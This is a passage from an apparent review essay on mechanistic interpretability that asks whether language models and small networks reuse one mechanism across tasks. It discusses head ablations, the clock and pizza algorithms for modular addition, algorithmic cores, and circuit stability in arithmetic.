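Some groups of heads had the expected attention pattern but not the expected effect. Ablating the five Pythia heads that attended most selectively to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points. On the city task, ablating the first five heads that Xu picked in Pythia raised accuracy even more, from 49% to 86%. Four of these five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, and all five attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one. Excluding heads that attended mainly to the first token revealed a useful group in Pythia, but the same filter removed the useful heads in OLMo.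 Xu therefore recommends also ablating each head separately.

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations share the same main group at a comparable strength, but this depends on what counts as comparable. On the city task, OLMo and OLMoE both relied most on heads that attend to the previous token, and both lost about two-fifths of their original accuracy without them. OLMoE relied most on these heads in three of its four tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally rely on them, but OLMoE is the only such model in the study.

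Within one model, the same heads can help with one selection task and interfere with another. In OLMo, ablating the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 6 points on names but lowered it by 32 on cities. In OLMoE, it raised accuracy by 26 points on names and lowered it by 38 on cities. The heads might still perform the same operation in both tasks, because information about the previous token could help on cities and interfere on names.

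A head can also contribute to a task without much effect on accuracy. Ablating the OLMoE heads that attend to the wrong name barely changed accuracy, but it cut the right name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu also had only one trained copy of each model. In Xu (2026), *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, small models trained from six different starting points used different individual heads for the same job, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The result for sequences in OLMo is also weaker than it looks, because ablating random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 58 points.

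Other studies also find that attention is an unreliable guide. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) identified heads that attend to the same parts of a pattern as people look at, and ablating these heads did less harm on average than ablating random ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of why models flatter users, found one head that stood out under ablation but that six simpler measures, most of them based on attention, had all missed.

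Ablating a head does not show what it does either. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found five heads in GPT-2 Small that mattered much more than random heads for copying a word. Ablating them also made correct answers to addition problems less likely, although the model never solved those problems even with the heads intact. The effect on copying was somewhat larger than the effect on addition, but when the test was repeated with more prompts, the difference was no larger than random heads might produce ($p = 0.27$). Heads like these could appear in the circuits for both tasks only because removing them disrupts the whole model.

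## Can different mechanisms be one algorithm described more abstractly?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in networks trained on modular addition, because they can write the competing algorithms as formulas. This work shows what someone has to establish before treating two mechanisms as one algorithm. However, it compares separately trained networks that all do the same task, so it cannot show whether one network reuses an algorithm across tasks.

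Modular addition works like a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, $a + b$ modulo $n$ is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $n$. The networks receive $a$ and $b$ and score each of the $n$ possible answers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. The networks usually learned to represent each number as a point on a circle:

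$$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi f}{59}$$

The whole number $f$ is the frequency. With modulus 12 and frequency 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face. With frequency 5, consecutive numbers are five places apart. A network typically uses several circles with different frequencies.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a transformer that seemed to add the angles of the two points, using the identity

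$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention can do.

They also trained transformers with fixed attention, which always gave both inputs equal weight and so could not multiply them in this way. These networks seemed to use another algorithm, the pizza, which averages the two points:

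$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. This takes only addition and absolute values, which MLP blocks can easily compute.

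The two algorithms score a candidate answer $c$ differently:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint is the same for both sums, 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

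To test this, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network's representation of the numbers. With fixed attention, accuracy fell to 32.8% and the network always failed for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, whereas with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. By Shapiro's criterion, the clock and the pizza are different realisations of modular addition, because multiplying and averaging are different ways to combine the inputs.

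### A procedure that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 12 = 3 × 4. For example, the sum of 10 and 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so its value modulo 12 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. The sum also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the value must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists.

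This method cannot break up a prime modulus such as 59. On McCracken and colleagues' account, each frequency instead favours a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the sets have in common. With $m$ frequencies, a simplified formula for a candidate's total score is

$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(c-a-b)}{n}$$

The table applies the formula to 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2.

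| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 gives positive scores to candidates 1, 2 and 3, while frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 gets a positive score from both. When the scores are added, 2 is 1.60 above the next highest candidate, compared with 0.38 for either frequency alone. If the frequency divides the modulus, the candidates with positive scores can be exactly those that share a remainder. With modulus 12 and frequency 4, for example, all candidates that leave the same remainder when divided by 3 get the same score.

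By an approximate calculation, about $\ln n$ randomly chosen frequencies, where $n$ is the modulus, are enough to give the right answer a lead of more than 15% of its own score about half the time. For a modulus of 59, that is about four frequencies.

The evidence covers transformers with fixed and ordinary attention and MLP-only networks, all with one to four layers. The researchers fitted simple waves to the neurons' inputs and replaced the real values with the fitted ones. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add waves that depended directly on $a+b$, so the fit is a weaker test there. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus $n$, up to moduli of several thousand. One exception was MLP networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, which used about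 $n/2$ frequencies.

### A shared algorithm or a shared function?

McCracken and colleagues call the procedure an abstract algorithm but place it at Marr's computational level. The clock and the pizza are two algorithms for one function if the procedure belongs at that level, but two implementations of one algorithm if it belongs at the algorithmic level.

The remainder account seems better placed at the algorithmic level, because a network could compute the same function without combining frequencies. It could memorise all 3,481 sums modulo 59, or add the numbers normally and subtract 59 whenever the total reached 59 or more. The account therefore describes how a network adds, but it doesn't specify how each frequency turns two points on a circle into scores. The clock and the pizza are two ways to do that step. This fits McClamrock's view that a step in one algorithm can be a problem for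 a lower-level algorithm to solve.

Largely the same group later questioned whether the networks differ much even in that step. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together. In the first MLP layer, a neuron's input is roughly $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi')$, where the phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ activate it most. If the phases are equal, the input becomes

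$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The neurons then depend only on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza, and their joint activity forms a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, the activity keeps the two points separate and forms a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and neither case produces the clock's circle.

The researchers trained 703 networks of each type. In both types of transformer, the phases mostly matched. On a measure of the distance between distributions, the two types differed by only 0.02–0.03, while each differed by 0.17–0.21 from MLP networks that received the two numbers' representations side by side. Those MLP networks formed a torus. Even the trained network that Zhong and colleagues used as their example of the clock contained a disc.

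Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues may overstate their case when they conclude that the clock does not occur naturally. In the transformers with ordinary attention, a few neurons responded directly to $a+b$. The two types of transformer also still differed considerably in how symmetrically their scores responded to changes in $a$ and $b$, one of the measures that originally separated the clock from the pizza. In an appendix, the researchers describe both types as far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they learn the disc. The evidence suggests that transformers with ordinary attention are closer to the pizza than researchers had thought, but not identical to it.

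### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for common structure without first proposing an algorithm. The method finds directions in a network's internal state that both vary between inputs and affect the output. If the matrix $H$ holds the activations and $J$ the sensitivity of the outputs to them, the strongest such directions come from the decomposition

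$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The algorithmic core is the small subspace that these directions span. It is sufficient for the task if the network still performs well when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

In the simplest experiment, three transformers learned to predict sequences made up of four symbols. Each symbol either repeated (75% of the time) or was followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional state. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, and removing it reduced accuracy to 24–26%, about chance.

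The three cores were nearly at right angles, so a direct comparison would have made them look unrelated. After a linear map aligned them, their correlations were 0.93 to 0.999. But in a larger comparison, even random three-dimensional subspaces had correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 in their two best-matched directions. Only the third direction clearly separated the cores (0.95) from the random subspaces (0.16).

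Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how each core's state changes from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences. However, any network that represented the current symbol in three dimensions would produce this match. The match shows that the cores contain the same information, but it is weaker evidence that the networks compute it in the same way.

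For addition modulo 53, cores appeared when the networks began to answer unseen sums correctly. Within each core, increasing the answer by 1 amounted to a set of rotations, as expected from the circle representation. The networks used different rotations and different numbers of them, which is compatible with the remainder account because it doesn't specify the frequencies. With further training, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, although the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same. A core can therefore change a lot without changing the network's answers.

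The names task is closer to selection. Schiffman studied it in six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Each model had one core at the repeated name and another at the last token, and the two together had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Keeping only these cores preserved the models' preference for the right name, and removing them reduced it towards chance.

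A linear map predicted the second core's state from the first's. When the researcher replaced the first core's state with one from a prompt that repeated the other name, a model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second core. A map translated from another model predicted 60% on average, compared with 0% when the translation used shuffled data. This is good evidence that the models share a relation between the two cores, but it doesn't show how the heads and MLP blocks between the cores produce that relation.

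The same approach could help to tell whether separate mechanisms in one model are copies or different in kind. Suppose that filtering lists and finding coloured objects have separate cores. If a map from the condition to the selected item worked for both tasks after translation, that would suggest that the cores are two copies of one mechanism. If it worked for only one task, the cores would probably perform different operations.

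### Comparing algorithms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a high-level account of how a model does a task, without first working out what that interpretation is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for approximate matches, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations.

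Nobody can list every implementation, so the researchers make variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task. They then ask whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be the closer match about half the time. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of comparisons in which the first and second models are closer to their own variants. The score, called congruity, is

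$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

It is 1 if both shares are one half, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant.

The researchers checked the method on networks with known algorithms. They built six transformers by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the six sorted the list, and the other two counted to find duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

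On the names task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. These findings are consistent with Schiffman's results, which did not include Pythia and concern a coarser relation between two points in the prompt.

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next word in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all next tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. But their theory assumes that both models do the same task and give similar outputs, so it does not directly cover this comparison.

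To apply the test properly to lists and coloured objects, a researcher would need:

- matched pairs of prompts, such as a list and a group of coloured objects with the right item in the same position;
- a common output, such as that position, so that "peach" and "blue" do not count as a difference in how the model selects;
- variants that preserve the selection step in each task while altering everything irrelevant to it;
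- comparisons with unrelated tasks, because two runs of one model may have similar representations whatever the task;
- a model with known, separate mechanisms for the two tasks, to check that the score is low when it should be.

Even then, a low score could mean that the representations differ by more than a linear translation, while the algorithm is the same.

### How abstract is too abstract?

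A sufficiently abstract description fits any network that gives the right answers. For example, Sun and Toneva describe a "trivial" interpretation that treats the whole model as a single step from input to output. Every accurate network implements it, so under this interpretation they are all equivalent. A description that includes every detail of a circuit, by contrast, has only one implementation. Sun and Toneva's upper bound on the distance between two interpretations also loosens as the interpretations become more abstract, so similar representations give a weaker guarantee that the interpretations are close.

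This is a version of the grain objection, and causal abstraction offers a way to limit it. A description has to predict what happens when researchers intervene on the network, using a restricted map between its variables and the network's internal states. In modular addition, three levels of description predict different things:

| Description | Which networks it fits | What it predicts about interventions |
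|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo $n$ | All accurate networks | Nothing about changes inside the network |
| Combines evidence from several frequencies | Those that the remainder account covers | Which wrong answers gain when a frequency is removed |
| Averages two points, then finds the slice | Pizza networks | Which pairs of inputs fail when only one circle remains |

In the example with modulus 7, removing frequency 2 should make 1 and 3 the closest rivals to the right answer, while removing frequency 1 should make 5 and 6 the closest. We couldn't predict either result from knowing only that the network adds modulo 7, so the remainder account does more than restate the function. But the account does not predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on that circle. The clock and the pizza can therefore count as one algorithm when we want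 to predict the effect of removing a frequency, but as two when we want to predict which sums the network will get wrong.

The same standard applies to Llama-70B's two ways of filtering lists. "Map, filter, reduce" describes both the lazy and the eager method, but it does not predict that inserting a flag on a wrong item has a much larger effect when the question comes first. A single description of both methods would have to specify when the model tests the items and where it stores the result, and the methods differ on both points.

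## What makes a network learn one mechanism or several?

Llama-70B can flag matching items as it reads a list only if the question comes before the list, so prompt order partly explains why the model filters in two ways. Researchers have also looked for more general causes in the operations a task requires, the training conditions, and the interference between tasks that share parts.

### Tasks that need different operations

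*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) trained transformers to follow a chain of pointers, starting from the last token of a sequence. In the number task, each pointer is the number of places to count back. In "a k m 2 1", the final "1" leads to the "2", which leads to the answer, "k". In the letter task, each pointer is a pair of letters, and the second letter leads to the earlier token that begins with it. In "a4 b7 cb dc", the final "dc" leads to "cb", which leads to "b7".

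The researchers describe the models' solutions as two operations. Index replaces a number with the token that many places back, if that token is a letter. Retrieval replaces a pair of letters with the earlier token whose first letter matches the pair's second letter. Repeating the operation once for each step in the chain brings the answer to the last token.

| | Number task (Index) | Letter task (Retrieval) |
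|---|---|---|
| Input | a k m 2 1 | a4 b7 cb dc |
| After one application | a k m k 1 | a4 b7 b7 cb |
| After two applications | a k m k k | a4 b7 b7 b7 |

The chains have the same structure, but the two operations need different kinds of attention. For a given final token, a purely positional head scores the other tokens only by where they are, and a purely symbolic head scores them only by what they are. A purely symbolic head cannot carry out Index. The answer is "k" in "a k 1" and "a" in "k a 1", but such a head gives each letter the same weight in both sequences, so its output is the same for both and must be wrong for at least one.

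For the converse, that a purely positional head cannot carry out Retrieval, the researchers rely on an earlier proof about a similar task. Intuitively, a positional head attends to the same places whatever the tokens are, so it cannot search for the one that begins with "b". Both results concern a single attention layer and leave open whether a head that mixes the two kinds of attention could perform either task.

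The trained models had 12 layers with one head each. Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. In the number model, positional heads in early layers performed Index and symbolic heads in later layers preserved the result. This model learned one-step chains first and longer chains as more positional heads developed. The letter model used only symbolic heads and learned chains of all lengths at about the same time. Either kind of head can preserve a result, so the number task did not require the later heads to be symbolic.

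The choice of mechanism affects how well a model copes with longer inputs. These transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. In a simple version of Index with one angle $\theta$, a query at position $n$ that contains the number $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$\cos\big((n-j-i)\theta\big)$$

The score is highest at the right position, $j = n-i$. But in a long sequence, some other position will be almost a whole number of turns away and score nearly as high. The right position's lead over the next-best one is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, which is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. In the corresponding version of Retrieval, each letter has its own angle and position adds no rotation, so with eight letters the right one leads its nearest neighbour by 0.29 at any length. These figures apply to the simple versions; a real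 head can combine several angles, which should increase the lead, much as combining frequencies does in modular addition.

The trained models differed as this analysis predicts. After training on sequences of 17 tokens, the letter model was more than 90% accurate on sequences of 850, while the number model barely generalised to longer sequences.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of both tasks to three commercial language models with reasoning switched off. GPT 5.4 scored 98% on numbers and 96% on letters at a length of 12, but 8% on numbers and 85% on letters at a length of 100. The other two models are less informative because they were already much worse with numbers at the shortest length. The researchers had also excluded models that scored below 85% on a short version of the letter task, and this selection favours letters. Accuracy alone does not show which heads the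 models used.

"Select the token that the last token points to" describes both tasks, but no purely positional or purely symbolic head could do both. Described in more detail, the tasks require different functions, so by Bechtel and Mundale's standard this is not multiple realisation. The researchers trained a separate model for each task and did not test what a single network would learn from both tasks. Still, the result may help explain why Chinchilla's correct-letter heads select partly by position while Llama-70B's filter heads select by meaning.

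### Training conditions

Networks trained on the same task can differ because of how researchers train them. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) use "solution degeneracy" to mean the variety among networks that do the same task equally well. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a given frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each task, they compared 50 networks that started from different random weights and reached a similar error.

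They measured variety in three ways:

- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' errors vary when the delay or the whole trial is twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** how much the networks differ in the way their activity changes over time. The researchers fit a linear rule $A$ that predicts each network's next state, then compare two rules after the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes them most similar.
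- **Weights:** how much the recurrent weights $W$ differ after the renumbering of units $P$ that makes them most similar.

The last two distances are

$$d_{\text{dynamics}} = \min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\rVert, \qquad d_{\text{weights}} = \min_P \lVert W_1 - P^\top W_2 P\rVert$$

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
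| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty on complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Fewer dynamics can solve a harder task, so networks that succeed at it have to be more similar. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed this as the contravariance principle. Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding channels. In the comparison task, they also lengthened the delay or required the network to report how much the pulses differed as well as which was larger. Each change made the dynamics more alike across networks.

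Feature learning is part of the explanation for why networks trained on harder tasks have less similar weights. A network can sometimes solve an easy task using patterns of activity that its random starting weights already produce, but for a harder task it has to build new ones. Its weights then move further from where they started, and networks with different starting points end up further apart. In support of this, weights changed more during training on harder tasks. The researchers also increased the strength of feature learning while keeping the task the same, and again dynamics became more alike and weights less alike. This is better evidence that feature learning is a cause than the correlation with difficulty.

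Network size and penalties on the weights work differently. A larger network and a penalty each leave less room for both the weights and the dynamics to vary. In a larger network, chance differences between individual units may average out. The researchers held the strength of feature learning constant when comparing network sizes, because widening a network normally weakens it. Penalties favour fewer non-zero weights or a lower rank, which removes features the task does not need.

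Different weights are weak evidence of different mechanisms, as the example of the rotated attention head showed. The weight measure here allows for renumbering units but not for reversing their signs. Reversing the sign of a unit's activity and of all its connections to the rest of the network doesn't change the output in these networks, so two networks that work identically could still count as far apart. Average distances also don't show whether the networks fall into distinct kinds. Agreement among trained networks doesn't mean that only one mechanism is possible, since Pagan and colleagues engineered working networks that training rarely produced.

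Huang and colleagues compared networks with one another, not tasks within a network. Their measures would not show whether a network that remembers 16 channels uses copies of one mechanism or several different mechanisms.

### Sharing and interference

When one network has to perform several tasks, sharing parts has both an advantage and a disadvantage. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues illustrate the disadvantage in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* with a 1975 experiment. With a little practice, people could repeat spoken words aloud while typing written ones, but even after extensive practice they could hardly learn to type spoken words while reading written ones aloud. Both combinations involve listening, reading, speaking and typing. But repeating speech needs only the sounds of words, and copying text needs only their spellings, whereas typing speech and reading aloud each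 need both. The two tasks in the second combination therefore compete to use the same representations for different words.

A small network shows how the conflict arises. Its input is a coloured word, and it can respond to the colour or the word, by speaking or by pressing a button, which makes four tasks. In the shared design, one group of hidden units represents colours and another represents words, and both groups connect to both kinds of response. The network can name the colour or press the button for the word, but if it does both at once, colour information also reaches the button response and word information also reaches the spoken response. A design with a separate group of units for each task avoids this, but it must learn to represent colours twice.

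Sharing helps because practice on one task improves representations that another task also uses. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), the learning process favours shared representations when tasks have a common structure. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off between shared and separate representations in deep image-processing networks, where training on single tasks or on several at once determined whether the networks shared representations. Practice at performing tasks simultaneously favours separate representations.

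A language model seldom has to filter a list and find a coloured object at the same token. If Musslick and colleagues are right, training should therefore put little pressure on the model to keep the mechanisms for these two tasks separate. Nobody has tested this prediction on them.

Tasks can also interfere when a network learns them one after another, because changes that help with a new task may harm performance on an old one. Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, tested whether attention reduces this interference. Each task combined a feature to judge, such as colour or shape, with a finger to respond with. They trained networks on some combinations, tested them on new ones, trained them on those, and then tested them again on the original combinations.

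The study compared ordinary multi-layer perceptrons with networks that had attention. In the networks with attention, a separate part processes the task cues and uses them to control how the stimulus is processed, for example by strengthening some signals and weakening others. These networks do not have a transformer's attention heads.

The benefit of attention depended on how the training tasks were related. If each feature and finger is drawn as a point, and each training task as a line between a feature and a finger, the tasks are connected when the lines link every point to every other, directly or through other points. They are disconnected if, for example, two features appear only with two of the fingers and the other two features only with the other two fingers. The table shows results after training on 8 of the 16 possible tasks, for two connected and two disconnected sets. Chance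 was 12.5%.

| | Perceptron | Networks with attention |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, connected training set | 38–43% | 54–88% |
| New tasks, disconnected training set | 0–16% | 0–65% |
| Original tasks after retraining, connected | 57–73% | 89–98% |
| Original tasks after retraining, disconnected | 1–52% | 15–90% |

When training covered only three of the nine combinations, all the networks scored about 24% on new tasks, so attention did not help. When training covered six, the perceptron scored 49% and the networks with attention scored 66–95%.

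The researchers also compared 17 connected sets of eight tasks each. The perceptrons forgot more when the tasks were more closely connected, which fits the idea that shared parts cause interference. Most of the networks with attention did better on new tasks when the training tasks were more closely connected, and they forgot little in any of the sets.

Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts chose which tasks the networks learned, so this is good evidence that the relations between tasks affect learning, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. Networks with attention developed separate layers for the feature cue and the finger cue when they trained on more combinations, but connected and disconnected sets produced very similar internal representations. So something other than this separation must explain much of the effect of connection.

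### Does a single mechanism generalise better?

A network that uses the same mechanism for every version of a task might cope better with new versions. Sun (2025) tested a form of this idea in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. For each version, Sun scores every connection by its importance rather than deciding which connections belong to a circuit. Two versions have similar circuits if their scores put the connections in a similar order. Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between versions.

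Sun compared the circuits Gemma-2-2B uses for 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for similarity, the problems formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model was 70% accurate when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one but 47% accurate with the numbers in the opposite order. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds formed a single group, so the circuits also had much in common.

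Sun describes this only as a potential causal link. Importance scores depend on how the model behaves, so getting more answers wrong could itself change the scores. The circuits could also differ for a reason unrelated to the errors.

Stability is not always desirable either. Sun studied how Phi-1.5 handles logical expressions with and without brackets. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value does not change the answer, but the model used different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%. With "and", brackets can change the answer: "not False and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. The model used different circuits here too, but its accuracy changed much less. Sun reasonably concludes that the right amount of stability depends on the task, but this means that a difference between circuits predicts failure only if we already know that the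 two versions need the same computation.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, examined a case where the computation clearly should be the same. They gave 13 language models addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model and format, the circuit was the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most at the last token.

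| Format | Median accuracy | Mean Jaccard index with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small but exceed the index of about 0.005 expected for two random sets of this size. Models whose English circuits overlapped more with their numeral circuits were better at English problems. This correlation could arise simply because more capable models have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

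Comparing problems within one model avoids that objection. De Varda and colleagues added up the importance of the numeral circuit's neurons for each word problem. The total was higher for problems the model solved, and the relationship was statistically reliable in 12 of 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The answer was almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little, and more likely to be right, though not guaranteed, when it contributed a lot. This relationship might still arise because easier problems both engage the circuit more and are more often solved.

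The researchers then ran a model on a problem with its plus and minus signs swapped, and replaced the activations of the numeral circuit's neurons with those from the original problem. This moved the model's preference back towards its original answer, more strongly on problems the model could solve. Random neurons predicted success much less well. The circuit's neurons therefore influence the answer, and their influence is related to accuracy, but the experiment does not show that making a model rely more on the circuit would correct its mistakes.

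A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as circuit overlap did for English problems in Llama-3.1-8B, and more for Spanish and Italian problems. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap predicts success.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B solved as Python code or as word problems but got wrong in symbols. They found late-layer neurons that mattered in all three formats and copied their activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none.

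Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from different activity in a shared circuit, not from different circuits. But they copied neuron activity from a successful run on the same numbers, including activity from layers where a linear formula could already recover the answer. The intervention may therefore have inserted the answer instead of repairing the calculation. If so, the formats share a way of outputting the answer, but the model could still calculate it differently in each.

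Copying activations from earlier layers, before the answer is available, would better test whether the formats share the calculation. To test whether sharing improves generalisation, researchers would have to vary the amount of sharing in otherwise similar networks, match their accuracy on familiar problems, and compare them on unfamiliar ones.
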